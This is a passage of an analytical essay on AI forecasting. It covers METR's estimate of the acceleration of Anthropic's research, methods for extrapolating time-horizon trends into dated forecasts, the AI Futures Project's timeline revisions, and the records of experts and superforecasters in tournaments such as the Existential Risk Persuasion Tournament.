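METR guesses, without using a formula, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which removes one rival explanation. METR also drew on interviews. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

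Staff surveys add very little evidence. In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. When Anthropic published an earlier survey with an average estimate of a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* exactly what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

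A simple model helps to connect these numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute here means the chips used to test new ideas, not to train the final model. If research compute stays fixed, research labour must grow 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. A true 12-fold gain in labour would raise the rate 3.9-fold, about twice what METR measured. Either the employees overestimated their gain, or the gain applied to only part of their work.

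Tadepalli argues that METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, 80 per cent, is too high. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing them. If labour and research compute both double, the rate of progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it only to 1.46 times the old rate. By that calculation, AI's share is 46 per cent. His objection is sound in that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from research compute. But he infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, without the company's data. One could also credit AI with the effect of the extra chips if AI was the reason for buying them. His argument is useful to forecasters because it implies that a chip shortage would remove much of the acceleration even if the AI researchers kept improving.

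Timing is another reason to doubt that AI caused the acceleration. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024, at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much with their code. Companies had begun to scale up new training methods from a very low base, and progress of that kind may be temporary. So the rate of progress has nearly doubled before for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. The acceleration that METR measured did begin at about the time AI became really useful to programmers, but that coincidence is the weakest reason for crediting AI with it.

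### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

An acceleration continues on its own only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build. If each generation makes research 40 per cent faster but the next one needs 25 per cent more work, the following two generations take 10.7 and 9.6 months. With the percentages swapped, they take 13.4 and 15.1 months. Progress can therefore slow down even when AI is helping a great deal with research.

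METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns, and no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. CNA reports that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR's finding is therefore stronger evidence for a faster pace over the past year than for any particular pace in 2028.

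The size of the speedup surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it below 2x. In September, in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, it gave a speedup of at least 1.5x. METR had also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the private indicators. METR judged that the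 public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The tiny gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety rules depend on thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

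METR's report has the same weakness for readers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could reveal only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

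Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is reasonable if the findings are right, but it also means that the public will see less of the evidence for acceleration as that evidence gets stronger.

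How far to trust the result depends partly on incentives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and a story of accelerating progress may attract investors. But the same story invites regulation and raises awkward questions about the company's thresholds, so Anthropic also has reasons to play it down. METR depends on AI companies for access, so it has reason to stay on good terms with them, but it has criticised Anthropic openly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey in it provided little evidence. METR also disclosed that members of its team disagreed about the new findings.

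Others could check the claimed acceleration without Anthropic publishing its methods. A second group could examine the same private data and make its own estimate. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. The data METR saw also included forecasts of a future model's results, which Anthropic could publish after releasing the model so that anyone could check their accuracy. Even without Anthropic's help, outsiders can watch Epoch AI's public index. If the acceleration is real and lasting, the scores of Anthropic's releases on that index should rise about twice as fast over the next year as they did before October 2025, unless the company starts waiting longer to release its best models.

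## Turning evidence into a dated forecast

METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. To turn this finding into a dated forecast, a forecaster has to name an event that somebody can judge, choose a series of measurements that leads towards it and extend that series. She then has to allow for whatever the series leaves out and assign probabilities to the result. Small decisions at any of these steps can move the date by years.

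### Naming the event

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says the prediction would be better if it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, explains that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true but gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

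"AI will soon do a month of programming on its own" is too vague to judge. A forecaster could instead predict that METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours, or one month of full-time work, before 2028. METR changed its tasks twice in 2026, so she should also decide in advance how to judge the forecast if METR changes them again or stops publishing.

### Extending the series

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

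months needed = doubling time in months × log₂(target / starting horizon)

Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about 16 hours in spring 2026. Reaching 167 hours takes 3.4 more doublings. That would take about 10 months at METR's rate for models since 2024 (89 days per doubling), 12 months at its November rate (3.6 months per doubling) and 24 months at roughly the average rate since 2019 (7 months per doubling).

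She may want 80 per cent success instead of 50. GPT-5's horizons at those two success rates were 2.45 doublings apart, so the stricter standard adds that many doublings if the gap still holds. The table counts from mid-April 2026 and uses a 2,000-hour working year.

| Event | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 3.6 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on one-month tasks | 3.4 | February 2027 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
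| 80% success on one-month tasks | 5.8 | September 2027 | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| 80% success on one-year tasks | 9.4 | July 2028 | February 2029 | October 2031 |

The event in the top row arrives 14 months later under the slowest trend than under the fastest. Under the middle trend, the event in the bottom row arrives 22 months after the one in the top row. Two people who both say "AI will soon do long projects by itself" can therefore differ more over what they mean than over how fast AI is improving.

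When Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought the milestone required, from three years to one. The AI Futures Project attributes that change to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. At the four-month doubling time he was using, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

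The forecast also depends on the starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from 40 hours in September and doubling every 3.6 months also gives April 2027 for the top row. The agreement is partly luck, because the two measurements come from different task suites and the older suite could hardly measure horizons above 16 hours. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons may also have changed. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, only two doublings below its 50% horizon. Using that ratio would bring the middle row forward by about seven weeks.

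### From the series to the event

Most people interested in METR's chart want to use it to predict something else, such as when AI will take over AI research. To forecast that, they have to start from the date when AI is expected to reach a given time horizon and add the time from then until AI takes over the research.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated this delay in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). He guessed that it would take about two years to get from 80 per cent success on one-month benchmark tasks to full automation of research engineering, and another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. Adding these gaps to January 2028 gives a date between spring 2030 and mid-2031. More than half of the wait from now would then come from gaps that nobody has measured, rather than from the trend on the chart.

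A single date also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Suppose she gives the 89-day trend a weight of 30 per cent, the 3.6-month trend 50 per cent and the seven-month trend 20 per cent, and gives each date in the middle row a standard deviation of five months. The probability that AI reaches 80 per cent success on one-month tasks is then 46 per cent by the end of 2027, 80 per cent by the end of 2028 and 95 per cent by the end of 2029.

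The last figure is overconfident because it assumes that one of the three trends will continue. If she reserves 15 per cent for a break from all three that delays the event beyond 2029, her probabilities fall to 39, 68 and 81 per cent. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made the same kind of correction in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). With his parameters, the project's model gave a 70 per cent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90 per cent chance by January 2035. He thought that was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent.

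Finally, she should write down what would change her mind. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach about 127 hours in March 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about 72 if it doubled every seven months. If measured horizons are typically wrong by a factor of two, a result of 127 hours is only 1.4 times as probable on the faster trend as on the slower one. By September 2027 the trends lead to about 400 and 130 hours, and a result of 400 would be 3.7 times as probable on the faster trend. She should therefore change her forecast very little in response to one new model, though a year of progress can justify a considerable change.

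### Updating on surprise

A forecaster who has stated her expectations should revise her forecast according to how far the result differs from them. If she expected the record to double by a certain date, a model that doubles it on that date gives her no reason to change her forecast, however impressive the model is. Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5 is a good example because he wrote down his expectations beforehand.

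A few weeks before GPT-5 launched, Greenblatt forecast its horizon in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (2025). He used o3's horizon of 1.5 hours and a doubling time of four months, which gave three hours for GPT-5. He lowered this to 2.75 hours, partly because of early reports about the model. He wrote that a horizon above six hours, two doublings beyond o3, would mean that progress in 2025 had been relatively fast and would probably remain so. A result below trend would count against fast progress in 2025 and 2026.

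The result was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 per cent to about 15, and by the start of 2033 from 50 per cent to 45.

He did this even though progress had sped up. By his figures, horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer term. But at the start of the year he had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August, and it hadn't. Someone who had expected the 210-day pace to continue should have moved their forecast earlier on the same evidence.

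Greenblatt's revision from 25 per cent to 15 per cent was smaller than it sounds. It cut the odds from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, which means he treated what he had seen as slightly less than twice as likely if automation wasn't coming by 2029 as if it was.

A reader objected that Greenblatt might be reading too much into a single release. OpenAI may have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors, in which case GPT-5 was a poor guide to what the company could build. The objection has some force, but Greenblatt was also relying on earlier models. He had counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 as mild disappointments before GPT-5 came out.

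Measurement error is a better objection. Greenblatt had forecast that GPT-5's horizon would be about 1.8 times o3's, and on METR's original tasks it was 1.5 times. On the revised tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes and o3's was 121, a ratio of about 1.8. So GPT-5 may have been very close to his forecast. It still wasn't the leap he had considered possible, so most of his reason for updating still holds.

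Progress in 2026 was faster than he had predicted. He had expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years. Starting from 214 minutes, that gives about 18 hours in September 2026, less than half of the working week reported for Astra. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary that appears to describe a later post of his, puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 30 per cent, up from 15. It gives the pace of progress in 2026 as one reason, since the forecaster had expected a slowdown.

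That more than reverses the earlier change, but the 2025 revision may still have been reasonable. A good forecaster can't know which way his next revision will go, because if he knew, he would already have made it.

### Three routes to one date

The AI Futures Project used to rely on METR's time horizons to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive. By August 2026 it had found two serious problems with this method. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can shift the forecast date enormously. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other methods, and each chose their own weights for combining all three.

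Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

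The estimate of present uplift is the weak input. Kokotajlo considers 1.04, from METR's later trial with programmers, something like a lower bound. With 1.2 instead of 2, the same formula gives May 2029, and with 1.04 it gives spring 2030. The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. They probably overestimate the help they get, but the three forecasters argue that this distorts the growth rate only if the overestimate has been growing. Kokotajlo still used a slower rate than the surveys imply, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

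The revenue method links the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 index points. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder, then find the index score that corresponds to that revenue. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

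| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. Kokotajlo also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario, judged that they were happening at about 75 per cent of the speed it described, and moved his date forward by a month.

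### Counting the same evidence twice

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, so he became slightly more confident. How much more confident he should be depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose a forecaster starts at odds of 1 to 4 and has three pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, she multiplies her odds by 27 and ends at a probability of 87 per cent. She should multiply by only 3, and end at 43 per cent, if all three reflect the same underlying fact.

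Kokotajlo's case lies between these extremes. The methods use different data, but they share one model of how computing power and algorithms will grow, and the same person chose the inputs for all of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says in a footnote that the forecasters may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Lifland had already seen the simplified uplift model's results when he set his uplift values.

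Forecasters can check which single mistakes would make several methods wrong at once. If growth in computing power stalls early in 2027, all three of these dates are too early. If Anthropic's staff misjudge their own productivity, that directly affects only the uplift date.

### The November forecasts

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. Lifland's previous median for it was about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

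They estimate from METR's figures that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Crediting AI with 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same result. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

A surprise of that size could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose somebody trusts the 4 per cent, and thinks METR would report such a figure half the time if it were true and a tenth of the time if it weren't. She should raise her estimate only to 17 per cent. Lifland and his colleagues decided instead that their model had probably been wrong, and list possible reasons in what they call a highly preliminary analysis. Their choice is defensible, because the model was only months old and other indicators had also been rising. But it gives great weight to a number that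 METR thought might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

They then forecast the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Main input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in uplift | Self-reported productivity | Mid 2028 |
| Growth in the share of research that AI does | Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
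| Rising uplift per point of the capabilities index | Self-reports, or an assumption of no automation a year ago | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the inputs describe one company, Anthropic, over roughly one year. If that year was unusual, most of the rows are wrong for the same reason. The last row's February date also comes from a small and untypical group of runs, since even with Kokotajlo's settings fewer than one run in 25 fitted METR's estimate. Also requiring the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May makes the predicted date later.

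Lifland and his colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would undermine their main conclusions. METR's report influenced their new dates more than any other source, and its redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, forecasters would have to subtract a large part of the 1.7. Anthropic has promised its own analysis in a statement by Sam McCandlish, which ETV Bharat reproduced. Forecasters can decide now what they would conclude if that analysis gave a much lower estimate than METR's.

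Others who expect fast progress were more restrained. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Lifland and Erdil

All these methods extrapolate from measurements of software work, so they help predict when general automation will arrive only if gains in software carry over to other work. The dispute between Lifland and Ege Erdil, mentioned earlier, is mainly about whether they do. Erdil doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to human-level AI.

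AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* shows where they part. It predicts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend. The other estimates when AI will saturate RE-Bench, the set of seven machine-learning problems discussed earlier, and then adds a delay:

date of superhuman coder = date of saturation + time to get from the benchmark to real work

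This approach requires a forecaster to know roughly what the benchmark leaves out and how long AI will take to learn it. Someone who shares Erdil's doubts can accept an early date for saturation but argue that the list of missing abilities is incomplete, so the delay could be decades. General automation would take longer still, because even a perfect AI coder may lack the abilities a nurse or a site manager needs.

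Lifland has partly conceded the point about measurement. He and his colleagues stopped relying on time horizons alone because they couldn't say which horizon would be enough. In his August forecast, he also gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder wouldn't exist by October 2070, so he takes very late dates more seriously than his median suggests.

Two findings from 2026 support opposite sides of the dispute. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. But when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. METR's result is more relevant, though it may rest on few examples, because P-Zero used verifiable tasks, which Erdil's side would expect AI to master first.

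Repeating METR's judgement tasks on each new model would be a fair test. If scores rise about as fast as time horizons, Lifland's forecasting method will gain a lot of support. If time horizons reach a month while AI still can't design an evaluation that METR's staff would use, Erdil's doubts will look much stronger.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no unmistakable sign that AGI is near will come, though some people would rather wait for one than work through these estimates. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, compared with a tenth of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

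Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no event before AGI to do the same for AI. He thought there would be evidence, but that people would keep disagreeing about what it meant.

METR's November report was nearly an alarm for one community. It led Lifland to move his median about three years earlier, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was among those who publicly reconsidered their forecasts. Mowshowitz complained that these people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, and asked whether they had really needed METR to confirm what the companies were already saying. His complaint fits Yudkowsky's account, since some people seem to have waited for a respected outsider to speak. There was no agreement outside that community, and two weeks later Naam used records from OpenAI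 and Google to argue that the forecasts behind the alarm were badly wrong.

So far, Yudkowsky's claim has held up. It is hard to refute, though, because a sceptic can't point to an alarm until nearly everyone has agreed that one has sounded. A forecaster can also learn almost nothing about dates from the absence of an alarm. If Yudkowsky is right, there would be no alarm either two years or 40 years before AGI, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

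When there is no alarm, people can agree beforehand on what they would treat as one. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would predict after various hypothetical test results. One question supposed that AI had matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027, and asked how likely AI progress would then be to become more than three times as fast. Forecasters who have answered such a question can still change their minds if the result arrives, but they will have to explain what they have learned since.

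## How accurate experts and superforecasters have been

Superforecasters earned the name by scoring well in forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics. AI experts seldom had their forecasts scored, so researchers had to collect old AI predictions from books, articles and interviews before they could judge them.

### Old predictions and their graders

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s, in *How We're Predicting AI*. Armstrong reduced each to a single date, for example by taking the middle of a range. Experts often disagreed by fifty years, and over a third of all predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like those that had already failed.

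Neither comparison has held up. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 per cent of predictions by people working on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers.

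AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that the comparison with failed predictions is flawed because those predictions are mostly short-range. By 2012, for example, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if its date was less than 22 years ahead. The failed predictions therefore can't show whether the rest are any good.

Experts do disagree so much, though, that most of them must be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala gave a good reason to expect this. People develop expert judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and most AI experts get no such feedback on their predictions of human-level AI. Public predictions are also a biased sample. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data, the predicted dates are about a decade earlier than those given in surveys of similar people, perhaps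 because people who expect human-level AI sooner are keener to announce their predictions.

Old predictions about technology in general are easier to check, because many of their dates have passed. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, asked Arb Research to grade the predictions three science-fiction writers made in their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' published non-fiction. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

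| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous cases | Share correct, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Whether 44 per cent is good depends on how hard the predictions were, and the graders could only guess at that. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in the same author's average. Some verdicts are also debatable. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. A reader of Karnofsky's post noticed that the graders had marked this prediction wrong.

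Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and none of those he could score as a percentage got more than 10 per cent. He gave Kurzweil 7 per cent on a list of predictions that an admirer had scored at 86 per cent. Such different scores for the same list show that the result depends mostly on the grader. The remedy is to write the question and the rule for judging it before anyone makes a forecast.

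### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages of discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

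The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025. Three of the AI questions were about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

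| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. But there were only four questions, and they weren't independent. Two of the tests were in mathematics, and all four results depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so anyone who misjudged that pace was likely to get all four wrong.

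The last column gives the likelihood ratios in favour of trusting the experts on AI. If the four outcomes are independent, the ratios multiply to about 65, which would give someone who began with no preference between the groups a 98 per cent chance that the experts are the better guide. If the outcomes amount to one surprise, the combined ratio is only about 3 and the chance is 75 per cent.

Correlation between the outcomes also makes the superforecasters' failure less surprising. If the four outcomes had been independent, their forecasts would have implied a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the outcomes were correlated, the chance could have been as high as 2.3 per cent, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but good forecasters will occasionally make one as bad.

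Much of this underestimation may come from a mistaken assumption that spending on training would grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of spending on the largest AI training runs with estimates by Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6 to 11 per cent a year and experts by 6 to 20 per cent, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 per cent. Over three years, spending rises by 37 per cent if it grows at 11 per cent a year, and sevenfold if it grows at 91 per cent. Anyone who expected 11 per cent had good reason to expect slow progress on every test.

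### Equal accuracy overall

Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

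The climate questions suggest how superforecasters could be less accurate than experts about AI but about as accurate overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did on both the AI and climate questions, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Six results are too few to establish a general tendency, but if superforecasters do tend to expect slow change, their ranking in any tournament will depend on how many of its questions concern fast-moving fields.

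Accuracy on these questions also doesn't help anyone choose between people who disagree about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100, so neither optimists nor pessimists about existential risk can claim a better record in this tournament. This doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant, because with only 38 questions, luck affects everyone's score and would hide a weak relationship.

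One question due in 2030 may separate the groups further. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts 9 per cent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' probability will have been only 1.09 times the experts', so they can gain very little from being right.

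### Simple rules and the median forecast

Zarnowitz argued in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance* (1967) that comparing economic forecasts with perfection is unrealistic, and that simple extrapolation is one of the fairer standards. The tournament's organisers used two such rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters, both experts and superforecasters, failed to beat either rule.

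This result is less bad than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for such questions, but it must have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose far above their 2022 levels. A rule that does best across 38 mixed questions may therefore be useless for the few that are relevant to forecasting AI.

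The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend. A median helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose five people predict that the best score on a test will be 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90 per cent, and it turns out to be 55. Their errors average 20 points, while the median is off by only 5. If the score turns out to be 95, their errors average 44 points and the median is off by 45. Combining forecasts doesn't help when nearly everybody is too low, as both groups were on AI.

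### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A tournament that stopped taking forecasts in 2022 can't show whether people have since learned from their mistakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and the general public, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

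The result is real, but the test had only 15 problems, according to a comment below the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 solved five and the experts had expected about two. A model that typically solved 14 per cent of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved only one problem, but different ones, making three in total. The set of problems also changes every quarter, and later sets may be harder. Because the question is about the highest score on any set, its answer can't fall below 33 per cent.

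The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are a better test because that measure draws on many more tasks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives it as 3 hours 6 minutes, while some other accounts put it nearer four hours. Most or all of the increase that the panel had expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

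Extrapolation would have done better only for someone who picked the right trend. The table starts from 1.5 hours on 20 April and applies three of METR's doubling times. These are for 50% horizons, but METR has found similar doubling times for 80% horizons.

| Trend continued to 31 December 2026 | Doubling time | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
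| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months. Whether or not they reasoned this way, their forecast continues the oldest trend and ignores the faster pace of the previous three years. Extrapolation therefore also requires judgement about which years are still a guide to the future, and that choice alone changes the forecast threefold.

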